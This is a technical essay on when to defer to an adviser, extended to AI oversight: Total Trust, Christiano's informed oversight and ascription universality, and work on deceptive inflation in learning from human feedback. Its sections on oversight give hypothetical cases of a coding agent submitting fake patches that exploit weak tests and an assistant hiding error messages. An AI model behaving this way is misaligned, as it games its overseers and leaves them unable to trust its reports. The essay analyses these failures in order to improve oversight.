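The average form fails for the modest expert, since the estimate you expect from A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, not your 0.5. Yet A is closer to the truth than you are wherever the fault is, and you would never prefer to decide a bet on its location yourself. So the average form is neither necessary nor sufficient for delegation. A company that chose its overseers by checking that their estimates averaged out to its own would accept the anti-expert and reject the modest expert.

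Your own estimate should stay at 0.5, even though you expect A's to be 0.55, because you wouldn't adopt A's estimate on hearing it. If A said 0.9, you would become certain that the fault was in the software, and if A said 0.2, you would become certain that it was in the hardware. Those two revised estimates, 1 and 0, average 0.5, so the law of iterated expectations holds for your own future estimates, though not for A's.

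### Why a threshold survives

Dorst and colleagues propose Total Trust as the right rule for deferring to a modest expert. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | E_A[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

The matching rule for "at most" follows if you apply this one to −X.

Suppose Tom is the better-informed reviewer, so A's probability of a software fault is 0.2. If Tom learned that A's probability was exactly 0.2, he would realise that he was A and that the fault was in the hardware, and his own probability would fall to 0. If he learned only that A's probability was at least 0.2, his own would stay at 0.2, because A's would be at least that high even if A were Ines. If Ines learned that A's probability was at least 0.9, hers would rise from 0.9 to 1.

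Dorst argues in general terms that if an expert's opinions tend to be higher when the truth is higher, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t can't be a reason to lower that estimate. An expert whose estimate was already at least t would therefore keep it at least that high after learning this. You should react as the expert would, so your estimate should be at least t too. An exact value, or a range such as "between 0.2 and 0.5", also puts an upper limit on the expert's estimate. That limit may be evidence that the truth is lower, so it can push your estimate below the exact value or the bottom of the range.

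The argument assumes that the expert's opinions correlate positively with the truth, but the anti-expert's do not. If you learn that the anti-expert's probability for a software fault is at least 0.8, you know the fault is in the hardware.

It also matters that Total Trust covers every kind of quantity, not just the probabilities of propositions. Dorst had conjectured that a threshold rule for probabilities, including conditional ones, would be enough to make delegation worthwhile in every decision. Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample by computer. It has three worlds, and the adviser's opinions differ in each.

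| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Your probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Adviser's in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Adviser's in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Adviser's in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

You trust this adviser's probability for every proposition, in the threshold sense. But the adviser will certainly accept the bet, and you expect the bet to lose money. Total Trust rules this case out, because you already know that the adviser values the bet at 0.3 or more, and so learning this leaves your estimate at −0.26.

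### Why Total Trust is equivalent to delegation

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an adviser if and only if, for every possible decision, you consider letting the adviser make it at least as good as making it yourself with your current information.

One half of the proof shows that whenever Total Trust fails, there is a decision you would rather make yourself than leave to A. Suppose your estimate of X would be below t if you learned that A's was at least t, and the choice is between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. If the sum is close enough to t, A will choose X exactly when A's estimate is at least t. In those cases you expect X to be worth less than the sum, so you would do better to take the sum yourself.

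The proof of the other half is by contradiction and takes three steps. Suppose that you totally trust A, but that in some decision you expect a particular option to do better than letting A choose. Define an option's advantage as its payoff minus the payoff of whatever A chooses.

1. You expect the option to have a positive advantage. There must be some possible state of A's opinions in which A expects this too. Otherwise you would be certain that A's estimate of the advantage was zero or less, and by Total Trust, yours would be as well.
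2. Look through all of A's possible states and all the options, and find the combination with the largest expected advantage. Call that advantage M. It is greater than zero. The option in this combination must be the one that A would choose in that state, because the option with the highest expected payoff also has the highest expected advantage.
3. Suppose you learn that A's estimate of this option's advantage is at least M. Then A must be choosing it, because if A preferred another option, A would expect that one to have an advantage greater than M. But if A is choosing it, its advantage is exactly zero. Your estimate is therefore zero, whereas under Total Trust it should be at least M.

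It may seem odd that A could expect an option to do better than A's own choice. A modest expert can, because it isn't sure which opinions are the expert's, and so isn't sure what the expert will choose. The proof shows that if you totally trust A, A never has enough doubt for this to happen. (Ties between options need extra care, and the paper treats them separately.)

### Accuracy

Dorst and colleagues also prove that, as with Alice's forecasts of rain, trusting an adviser on every quantity amounts to expecting them to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure. A measure, such as squared error, is reasonable if you minimise your expected penalty by reporting your actual estimate.

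If you would trust an adviser with every decision, you must expect the adviser to be at least as accurate as you, because choosing which number to report, with a penalty for inaccuracy, is itself a decision. The converse is harder to see, and it holds only if you expect the adviser to do at least as well on every reasonable measure of accuracy, applied to estimates of every quantity. In the three-world example, you expect the adviser to be more accurate about every proposition, but you would expect to score better yourself on a measure that depends mainly on whether an estimate of the bet falls on the right side of zero.

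An adviser's lower expected squared error is not enough to justify deferring to it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a machine has a fault. An inspector will be certain of the fault if there is one, and will put the chance at 40% if there isn't. You expect the inspector's squared error to average 0.128 and yours to average 0.16. But if the machine is worth shutting down only when the chance of a fault is above 30%, the inspector will always shut it down, and you would rather leave it running. Dorst and colleagues use these probabilities to show that an adviser can have a lower expected squared error for every quantity and still not deserve Total Trust. Selecting AI overseers by average squared error could lead to the same mistake, because an overseer with a low average error can still be unreliable near the threshold for acting.

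### How much doubt an expert can have

You can also tell whether an expert deserves Total Trust by looking at the opinions it might hold. Dorst and colleagues show that each possible set must be a weighted average of the opinions the expert would have if told that set was its own and the other sets it might hold.

Ines's 90% passes this test. If she were told that she was the better informed, she would put the probability of a software fault at 100%, while Tom puts it at 20%. Weighting her 100% by 7/8 and his 20% by 1/8 gives 90%. When each reviewer suspected the other's department, Ines put the probability at 20% and Tom put it at 80%. Her 20% fails the test because any average of 100% and 80% is at least 80%.

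Your own opinion must also be an average of the opinions the expert might hold. If you were 95% confident of a software fault, you would be more confident than either reviewer. You wouldn't want A to decide on a bet that breaks even at 92%, because you would accept it and A would turn it down wherever the fault was.

The threshold rule also limits how much your opinion can differ from what you think the expert believes. If you are at least 90% confident that the overseer gives the company's plan at least a 90% chance of success, your own probability must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Dorst shows that the same limit applies to an expert's opinion about its own expertise, so an expert with serious doubts about what it should think can't hold an extreme view.

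Total Trust rules out some kinds of self-doubt. If the expert is certain of something, it must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. The viewer of the unmarked clock violates this condition. When the hand is at 17, her evidence makes her certain that it isn't at 19. But she can't rule out that the hand is at 18, and if it were, her evidence would not rule out 19.

This makes the clock viewer an untrustworthy adviser on some bets. Suppose you haven't seen the clock and think that all sixty positions are equally likely. Someone offers an even-odds bet that the hand is at either 16 or 18. The viewer's evidence supports a probability above 1/2, which makes the bet worth taking, only when the hand is at 17, and then the bet loses. You would rather decline the bet yourself than let her decide, though you would gladly let her bet on whether the hand was in the top half of the dial.

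Someone who finds the clock convincing can therefore reject Total Trust as a general account of how evidence should guide belief. Dorst accepts that the condition on certainty is controversial, and defends it by arguing that weaker rules lead to paradox. The disagreement matters less for deciding whom to put in charge, because if an adviser's opinions are structured like the clock viewer's, there are bets you shouldn't let them make.

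### Infinite possibilities and different goals

Total Trust and delegation are provably equivalent in models with finitely many worlds. Weatherson shows that when there are infinitely many, either can hold without the other.

In one of his examples, a fair coin lands tails for the first time on toss number F. The adviser learns only that F is at least its actual value, so if F is 3, the adviser learns that F is 3 or more. You can choose among infinitely many bets, where bet number n pays 2ⁿ dollars if F is greater than n, and nothing otherwise. Each bet has an expected value of $1 to you. When F is 3, the adviser expects bet number 3 to pay at least as much as any other, so it may choose that bet. But bet number 3 pays only if F is greater than 3. If the adviser follows this pattern for every value of F, you never win anything, even though you totally trust the adviser. The proof in the finite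 case relied on finding the largest expected advantage, which doesn't exist here because the advantage the adviser expects grows without limit as F increases.

Weatherson's other example has bounded payoffs and shows the opposite failure. The adviser learns that F is at most its actual value, or learns nothing if the coin never lands tails. You would let this adviser make any decision, but Total Trust fails because of what the adviser would think if the coin never landed tails. That outcome has probability zero, so it can't affect the expected result of any decision. Weatherson doubts that models with unlimited payoffs are useful idealisations, so the first example is more a reason to apply the theorem carefully than to abandon it.

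The theorem assumes shared goals, which is a more serious limit for anyone delegating to people or AI systems. Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies the probabilities, but the decision must serve your preferences. Suppose A, the modest expert who gives the truth 0.9 or 0.8, is paid whenever you lose. At even odds, A will choose the wrong side of the bet every time, and you will lose as much as you would with the anti-expert, even though you would still be right to expect A's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

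## An overseer who scores an AI agent's actions

The modest expert who profited from your losses had good judgment but the wrong goal. A common way to give an AI agent the right goal is to have an overseer score its actions and train the agent to get high scores. The agent still chooses its actions, but it does so by predicting what the overseer will think of them. In a 2016 blog post, *Adequate oversight*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, considered when an overseer is good enough for this to work.

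### Forecasting the score

From the agent's point of view, the overseer is adviser A. Let X be the value of an action by the overseer's standards. E[X] is the agent's estimate of that value, and E_A[X] is the estimate the overseer will form after examining the action. The overseer's estimate is the action's score. The agent doesn't know the score in advance, so it takes the action with the highest expected score, E[E_A[X]].

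To do this, it goes through the different bodies of evidence, K₁, K₂ and so on, that the overseer might have when the time comes to score the action:

E[E_A[X]] = sum of P(Kᵢ) × E_A[X | Kᵢ].

P(Kᵢ) is the agent's probability that the overseer will have evidence Kᵢ, and E_A[X | Kᵢ] is the score the overseer would then give. If the two share a prior and the overseer will know everything the agent knows, the law of iterated expectations applies:

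E[E_A[X]] = sum of P(Kᵢ) × E[X | Kᵢ] = E[X].

The expected score of each action therefore equals the agent's own estimate of that action's value. An agent that tries only to maximize its expected score will pick the action it believes is best for the overseer.

This argument needs only the average form of iterated expectation, but that form must hold given everything the agent knows when it chooses. The anti-expert who judged the faulty project also satisfied the average form, from the viewpoint of someone who didn't know where the fault was. An agent that did know could predict all of the anti-expert's mistakes, and would benefit from them if the anti-expert were scoring it.

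### A hybrid prior

If the agent and the overseer have different priors, the agent still acts as if maximising expected value, but under a hybrid prior. The hybrid prior combines the agent's probabilities for what evidence the overseer will see with the overseer's probabilities given that evidence.

Suppose a coding agent is deciding whether to submit a patch, and the overseer will run tests before scoring it. X is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it doesn't.

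| | Agent | Overseer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patch passes the tests | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that it works if it passes | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that it works if it fails | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance that it works | 50% | 55% | 76% |

The hybrid figure is higher than either party's own. If the agent could instead submit an older patch that both agree has a 70% chance of working, both would prefer the older patch before seeing any test results. The agent would still submit the new patch, because it expects that patch to score 0.76.

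If the agent is better at predicting test results and the overseer is better at interpreting them, 76% is the best of the three estimates. But the agent's figures imply that a broken patch passes the tests 64% of the time, while the overseer's imply 11%. If the agent is right, it is taking advantage of the overseer's misplaced faith in the tests.

### Arguments the overseer never sees

A shared prior would not be enough for real reasoners, because they don't have time to work out every consequence of what they know. An overseer can be more capable than the agent and still spend much less time on a particular action. The agent may therefore find arguments that the overseer never considers, including an argument that the overseer will overrate the action. The agent then expects the action to score more than it is worth, which gives it a reason to choose the action that is unrelated to the action's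 value.

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that the overseer's score must be an efficient estimate relative to the agent, which means in effect that the agent can't predict which way the score will be wrong. The entry explains that an overseer more intelligent than the agent can still fail this condition when an answer is easy to produce and hard to check. For example, an agent might fill in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, and the overseer wants to know whether the rest can be completed. The overseer may be the better solver, but most of the solutions it finds won't match the part the agent filled in.

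Cryptography provides a more extreme example. A one-way function scrambles its input, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants the scrambled version of some input beginning with 111. The agent can easily make one by choosing such an input and scrambling it. The overseer can't tell the result from any other string, and so has no good way to score it.

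### When a search chooses the action

Suppose the overseer gives 8 out of 10 to every action of a certain type. Nine in ten of these actions are worth about 8.9 and one in ten is worth nothing, but the overseer can't tell them apart. The rating is right on average, since an action of this type picked at random has an expected value of 0.9 × 8.9 + 0.1 × 0, or about 8.

Now suppose the agent searches for actions that will get an 8. It has no reason to prefer the valuable kind to the worthless kind, so its choices depend on which it can find. Say it works on 100 coding tasks, and the overseer gives an 8 to any patch that passes the tests and comes with a clear explanation. On 50 tasks the agent finds a real fix. On the other 50 it can't find one, but it does find a patch that passes by exploiting a weakness in the tests. Half of its choices are now worthless, and their average value is 0.5 ×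 8.9, or about 4.4. If I stands for the fact that the agent's search chose the action, then

E[X | E_A[X] = 8] = 8, but E[X | E_A[X] = 8 and I] ≈ 4.4.

You could trust the rating until you learned how the agent chose the action. The same problem arose when the messenger passed on the coin-toss report only after seeing tails, even though the messenger had no stake in the result.

The damage depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose that on every task it could instead have made a modest improvement that was worth 6 and that the overseer would have rated 6. The agent never chooses this improvement, because it can get a score of 8 without it.

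An overseer who discovers the true average might permanently lower the rating for this type of patch to 4.4. The agent would then make the modest improvement every time, and the average value would rise to 6. But it would abandon 50 real fixes worth 8.9 each. If it had submitted those and made modest improvements on the other tasks, the average would have been 7.4. To get that result, the overseer must be able to tell real fixes from fake ones, or at least respond when the agent stops submitting fakes.

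### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest-scoring option can also disappoint the overseer when nobody knows more than they do. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if you take noisy estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, you should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is your expected disappointment if you choose the option with the highest estimate. With ten options, it is 1.54.

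Ben-Haim's proof compares the option you chose with the one that is truly best. You chose the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the best option's, but its true value is no higher. You have therefore overestimated your option by at least as much as you overestimated the best one. The overestimate of the best option averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and which option is best doesn't depend on the noise in the estimates.

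The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced the originally published figure of 0.22 to an error in their simulation.

The curse can lead to bad choices as well as bad forecasts. A commenter on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50.

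The optimizer's curse doesn't contradict the law of iterated expectations, though it may seem to. In Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026), one reader raises this worry and then resolves it by noticing that the payoffs in question are estimates from samples. The word "unbiased" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings, which Senn (2008) separates in *Comment on Article by Gelman*. Direct unbiasedness means that, for a given true value, the estimates average to that value. Inverse unbiasedness means that, for a given estimate, the true values average to that estimate. The conditional form of iterated expectation is inverse unbiasedness, and the estimates in Smith and Winkler's example are unbiased only in the direct sense.

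Their remedy is to combine the noisy estimates with a prior, using Bayes' rule, and choose the option with the highest resulting expectation. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates why this works. He simulated batches of ten drugs, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measurement errors with variance 4. The correct estimate is then a fifth of the measured effect. In 500 runs he picked a drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measurement. The slope relating true effects to measured ones was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the drugs with the highest measurements. So if a drug's measured effect is 3, the estimate of its true effect should be 0.6, whether or not it had the highest measurement in its batch.

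Selection makes no difference here because Senn chose the winners using only the measurements, and a correct estimate already takes those into account. The estimate does have to use all the relevant measurements. If drugs in the same class tend to have similar effects, the losers' results are evidence about the winner. In another of Senn's examples, the correct estimate for a drug with a measured effect of 3 is 2 if the drugs are unrelated. If all drugs in the class have exactly the same effect, and 99 others averaged 1, his formula gives an estimate of about 1. The remedy therefore depends heavily on the prior, and Ben-Haim questions where a decision maker would get one.

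The overseer's rating of 8 for the patches was already a correct expectation given the overseer's evidence, so it wasn't subject to the optimizer's curse. If the overseer had used only that evidence to pick an action with the highest rating from a thousand actions, it would still have been worth 8 on average. The average fell to 4.4 because the agent's choice depended on which tests it could exploit, which the overseer didn't know. So a company that marks down all its high scores to correct for the optimizer's curse may still be rewarding fake fixes.

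### Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning

Christiano's proposed remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its decision. If the agent has noticed that a patch exploits the tests, the overseer will notice too and can give it 0. The overseer once again knows everything the agent knows, so the original argument applies. Arbital objects that the overseer would need to understand how the agent's mind is organised, and would prefer a method that assumes less. (Christiano's 2019 definition of ascription universality makes a related demand on overseers for every computation, including the agent's thinking.)

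The overseer will find it harder to see the agent's reasoning if the agent has to cooperate, because the agent would lose 8 points each time it admitted that a patch was fake. But if an agent with a real fix can prove the fix is real, it will, because proof raises its score from 8 to 8.9. The overseer can then infer that a patch without proof is probably fake. This would solve the Sudoku problem, since the agent can show the completed grid.

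It doesn't work when the only thing anyone can prove is that an action is bad. Suppose the overseer wants a string that is *not* the scrambled version of any short input beginning with 111. An agent that picked its string at random did what the overseer wanted but can't prove it. An agent that cheated could prove it by revealing the input, but has no reason to. Both stay silent, so the overseer can't tell them apart.

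A comment on the Arbital entry points out this difference between the examples and suggests that realistic decisions will involve many arguments on both sides. It is then difficult to get the agent to reveal the arguments against its own action. Rewarding it for useful information creates another problem, because an agent that also chooses the action will favour actions it has a lot to reveal about.

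The overseer could instead rely on a separate observer to work out what the agent believes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests an observer on cases where an assistant's training gives it a reason to be dishonest. In one test, the observer must judge whether a coding assistant's proposed action is a legitimate step towards solving the user's problem or a way of cheating. An observer that can detect the agent's unstated beliefs could help even if the agent had no incentive to disclose anything.

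### Modelling the overseer's mistakes

Overseers will sometimes be wrong about what the agent did, and another approach is to model their mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The paper shows that when these people see only part of what happened, standard training favours behaviour that looks good to them, so it maximises E[E_A[X]] when it should maximise E[X].

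In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If the user tends to assume that no errors means nothing failed, the assistant learns to hide error messages.

To see what else can go wrong, define the overestimation error as the amount by which the overseer's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Define the underestimation error in the same way for estimates that are too low. Then

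average score = average value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

For the coding agent, this is 8 ≈ 4.4 + 4 − 0.4. The overseer overrates each fake patch by 8 and underrates each real one by 0.9. If the agent submitted only real fixes and made modest improvements elsewhere, its average score would be 7, though the average value would be 7.4. Training on these scores therefore favours submitting fake patches.

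The equation also shows the two ways a worse agent can match or beat a better one's score. It can increase the overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reduce the underestimation while lowering the value achieved, which they call overjustification. It may also do both. An assistant that fills its log with needless detail so that the user will notice its good work is engaging in overjustification.

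Lang and colleagues add that the gap between score and value would disappear if the overseer knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Even without looking at individual actions, such an overseer would know that half the patches were fake, and would raise the rating as soon as the agent stopped submitting fakes. The fixed rating of 4.4 failed because it didn't change with the agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since it assumes that the overseer already has the knowledge that oversight is supposed to provide.

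*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a person's feedback as an evaluation of what they believed the AI system did. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the training process accounted for that belief, it could learn from the same feedback that people value grasping the ball.

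The method can also correct for flaws that a person misses. Suppose a reviewer gives 5 to a piece of code that she thinks is valid, with no other notable features, and −3 to another that she thinks is the same except for a security flaw. The gap implies that she values a security flaw at −8. If the first piece also had a security flaw that she missed, its correct score is 5 − 8 = −3. But if she had never noticed a security flaw in any code, her scores would not show how she values them. In Lang and Forré's version of this example, a reward function that treats security flaws as desirable fits such scores as well as the correct one does.

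The method therefore needs people to notice every important kind of flaw at least some of the time. It also needs a model of what those people believe and a way to detect what is really there. Lang and Forré suggest reading both from the internal representations of AI models. To imitate a person's blind spots, they would prompt a capable model to take that person's perspective, or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call the proposal preliminary, and their results are theoretical. The coding company would still need a model that represents the difference between real and fake fixes, though the model wouldn't have to report it honestly.

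Overseers can also misjudge how far to trust the agent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who think an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it inappropriately, and notes that research on overseeing advanced AI has rarely examined this. For example, an overseer might give a doubtful patch an 8 because they assume an expert agent must have had good reasons for submitting it. But this agent submits whatever it thinks will score highest, so its choice shows only that it expected the overseer to approve. The overseer's reasoning would be sensible if the agent instead submitted whatever it thought was most valuable.

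## An amplified system trusted over every simpler computation

The coding agent's fake patches passed because its search had found something the overseer didn't know. To rule this out, you need to say what it means for one reasoner to know everything another knows, even when the other is a program that never states its beliefs. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano 2019) proposes a definition, called ascription universality, for overseers built by iterated amplification or debate. Roughly, such an overseer is universal if you would trust its answers over the beliefs of any simpler computation, whatever you learned about the beliefs of either. Christiano calls the definition preliminary.

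### Ascribing beliefs to a program

An overseer, A, supervises a computation, C, which might be a chess program, an AI agent, or the whole process that trained the agent. A answers questions in ordinary language, so you find out what it believes by asking. Christiano considers this good enough for a system whose job is to answer questions, though it wouldn't work for someone who lied or didn't speak the language.

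Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, because C may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly. If C plays chess, you can assume it is trying to win, then work out what it would have to believe to choose the moves it does. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, you can say that C knows the number is prime. You can also ascribe beliefs to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions, such as when a bilingual system is answering in Spanish.

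Different ascriptions can give the same program different beliefs. If you assume that the chess program is trying to look like a human player, you will infer beliefs about human habits as well as chess. One commenter objected that you can't generally deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs, because you first have to decide how the system is irrational. The definition requires A to compete with all the reasonable ascriptions, so you don't have to pick the right one. But it needs a limit on what counts as reasonable, and Christiano says this is its most informal part.

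His rule of thumb is that whoever ascribes beliefs to a computation must not do the work that makes those beliefs accurate. A program that answers "yes" to everything will say "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied the knowledge themselves. Silly ascriptions, such as saying that an addition program has beliefs about what pleases God, do no harm because A can easily compete with the ascribed beliefs. C is hard to compete with only when it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

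### Dominance

E_C denotes the beliefs that some ascription gives to C. We can't define "A is better informed than C" to mean that A's estimate of every quantity is closer to the truth, because no reasoner can meet that standard. Suppose three coins land heads, tails and tails. Before seeing them, you expect 1.5 heads. If you see that the first one landed heads, you raise your estimate to 2, which is further from the true total of 1, even though you have learned a true fact.

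Christiano therefore compares A and C from the viewpoint of a third party, who in this case is you. A dominates C from your viewpoint if

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" fact Φ about the beliefs of A and C. In words, whatever you learn about what the two of them think, your estimate of X equals your average forecast of A's. This is the law of iterated expectations with the added requirement that it must survive any information about A and C.

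A bounded quantity stays within fixed limits. A nice fact is simple to state, and you could confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to a limited precision (technically, it is "open in the product topology"). For example, "A's estimate is between 0.69 and 0.71, and C's is below 0.2" is nice. "A's estimate is exactly 0.7" is not, because checking more decimal places could refute it but never confirm it.

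Dominance is hard to achieve because it must hold for every quantity. In the earlier temperature example, C's forecast added nothing to A's, but C still knew more than A about the one influence it had measured. So A did not dominate C in Christiano's full sense.

Dominance also depends on how A reaches its answers. Suppose one program tests whether 113,327 is prime by trying possible divisors, and another just prints "prime". Their outputs are identical, but you have a reason to trust only the first.

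### A family of overseers

No single overseer A can dominate every computation, because there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with a member A[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal from your viewpoint if each A[C] dominates all the beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C.

He would like A[C] to need only slightly more resources than C. The model for this is a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown.

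In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. One candidate for A[C] is a debate between perfect debaters that runs longer the more complex C is. Another is max-HCH, a version of HCH that can search perfectly for the best answer. Christiano hopes that for some constant k greater than 1, max-HCH with a budget of kn dominates max-HCH with a budget of n.

To answer a question, a third candidate uses a perfect search over every possible piece of advice up to about the length of C's description. HCH rates how informative each piece would be, then answers the question using the best one. The advice could include C's whole program if that were the most useful thing to know.

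In the practical version, nobody can search perfectly, but A[C] can examine C for hints. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate between systems that train alongside the network and can refer to its training examples. Christiano doesn't expect any practical version to be universal unless the corresponding idealised one is, and he thinks all the practical versions he lists need further mechanisms.

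### Why A's estimate replaces yours

It would be natural to assume that dominance only requires you to prefer A's beliefs to C's. A reader put a version of this to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, asking whether you have to trust A over your own beliefs only if you are simple enough to be one of the computations it dominates. Shah replied that you have to trust A in any case, and gave a short derivation. Reconstructed from Christiano's definition, it goes like this:

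1. By the definition, E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ] for any nice Φ.
2. Let Φ be the fact that A's estimate is y. Then E[X | E_A[X] = y] = E[E_A[X] | E_A[X] = y].
3. If you know that A's estimate is y, then you expect A's estimate to be y. So the right-hand side is y.
4. Therefore E[X | E_A[X] = y] = y.

The last line is Reflection. None of the steps mentions C's beliefs or how sophisticated you are. If you thought a plan had a 50% chance of success and A puts it at 70%, you must move to 70%, even if you have thought about the plan for longer than A has. (Strictly, Φ should give a range, because an exact value isn't nice. If it says that A's estimate is within 0.01 of 0.7, the same steps put yours within 0.01 of 0.7.)

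The reader then asked in what sense you trust A *over* C, if you simply adopt A's estimate. Shah's answer was that Φ can also contain any amount of information about C. If you learn that A's estimate is y and C's is z, the derivation gives

E[X | E_A[X] = y and E_C[X] = z] = y,

whatever z is. But Φ can't contain information about the beliefs of some other reasoner, D. If you learn what D thinks, you may have good reason to depart from A's estimate.

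For example, suppose three coins land heads, tails and heads. You have seen none of them, C has seen the first, A has seen the first two, and D has seen only the third. C expects 2 heads in total and A expects 1.5. You should expect 1.5, since A has already taken account of everything C saw. Then you learn that D also expects 2. The third coin must have landed heads, so you should move to 2. D's prediction changes yours and C's doesn't, even though they are the same number, because only D had evidence that A lacked.

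So even if a company's overseer dominates the company's own AI agent, you may still need to listen to another company's AI system, or to a journalist who has spoken to the supplier's accountant. You could ask for an overseer that dominates a larger computation that includes D, but it would need access to D's evidence, because A couldn't work out how the third coin landed just by thinking longer.

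### What A has to know

To pass the test, A must also know everything you know. A commenter gave the example of a random number that you have just thought of. If you picked 6 from the numbers 1 to 10, A's best estimate is 5.5, but yours is 6 whatever A says, so A fails. This ignorance seems harmless, and the commenter wanted a definition that would allow it.

The commenter suggested requiring only that once you know A's estimate, further facts about the beliefs of A and C don't change your own estimate. The secret number passes this test, because your estimate stays at 6. Christiano replied that the new condition doesn't solve the problem and gave an abstract counterexample, which can be illustrated with two boxes that each contain either $0 or $10. A and C have looked inside both. You have looked inside neither, but only you know that X is the amount in the second box. You learn that A's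 estimate of X is $5, so you infer that one box is full and the other is empty, and your estimate is $5 too. Then you learn that A is certain the second box is full, and your estimate rises to $10.

You could fix this example by telling A which box matters, as Elga's rule for gurus suggests. But the definition covers every quantity at once, so you would have to tell A everything you know.

Universality depends on whose viewpoint you take. Christiano says that a debate he judges himself might be universal from his viewpoint, but one that somebody else judges can't be unless he believes that the judge knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the same is true of any product that engineers build.

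He is more concerned about what happens if you limit what the people inside HCH can read. He doubts that HCH would be universal without such limits, because people may behave badly when given arbitrarily complicated inputs. But people may use some of their knowledge only when they read long inputs. A system whose members see only short messages would lack that knowledge, so it would fail the test from your viewpoint.

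You could instead apply the test from the viewpoint of someone who lacks the same knowledge, but a commenter saw no reason to trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied with an example in which you are convinced that you would expect an AI system to produce good outcomes if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly reassured, though the system might still cause a disaster that your knowledge of chemistry would let you foresee. Reassurance is reasonable if chemistry is one of many subjects and the system has no special reason to exploit it. It is less reasonable if the missing knowledge is about the inputs most likely to mislead people, and the limits on HCH might remove that knowledge. Christiano accepts that the dependence on viewpoint is a defect. He would prefer a definition based on when beliefs are justified, but he doesn't see how to write one.

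### Certainty about its own beliefs

The definition also implies, though Christiano doesn't say so, that A must be certain of any nice fact Φ about the beliefs of A and C whenever Φ is true. Let X be 1 if Φ is true and 0 if it is false. Once you learn Φ, your estimate of X is 1, so under the definition you must expect A's estimate of X to average 1. That estimate is the probability A gives Φ, which can't be more than 1, so it can average 1 only if it always equals 1.

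A must also be certain when Φ is false. Before you learn anything, you must expect A's estimate to equal your own probability for Φ on average. A's estimate is 1 in every case where Φ is true, so those cases alone account for the whole average. Its estimate must therefore be 0 in all the others.

So A can never be unsure about what it thinks or what C thinks. This rules out modest reasoners, as Reflection did when applied to every question. Yet you would have let the modest expert on the faulty project make any decision about the fault for you, so an overseer could deserve to be in charge and still fail Christiano's test.

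Christiano warns that the condition becomes tricky when X depends on what A or C will do. Suppose X is 1 if A's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate A gives is wrong, and no overseer can satisfy the condition for X. He suggests that avoiding such paradoxes requires at least continuity. For example, if X is 1 minus A's estimate of X, then X changes continuously with that estimate, and A can correctly answer 0.5.

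Requiring X to be continuous would rule out a quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 when Φ becomes true, but A would still have to know its own beliefs. Suppose X rises steadily from 0 to 1 as A's probability that a plan will succeed goes from 0.69 to 0.71, and stays at 1 above that. If you learn that A's probability is above 0.71, you know that X is 1. A must then also be certain that X is 1, and therefore that its own probability is at least 0.71. A real system might not be sure how it would answer a question it hasn't yet considered, let alone what C believes about it.

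### Rating an agent's actions

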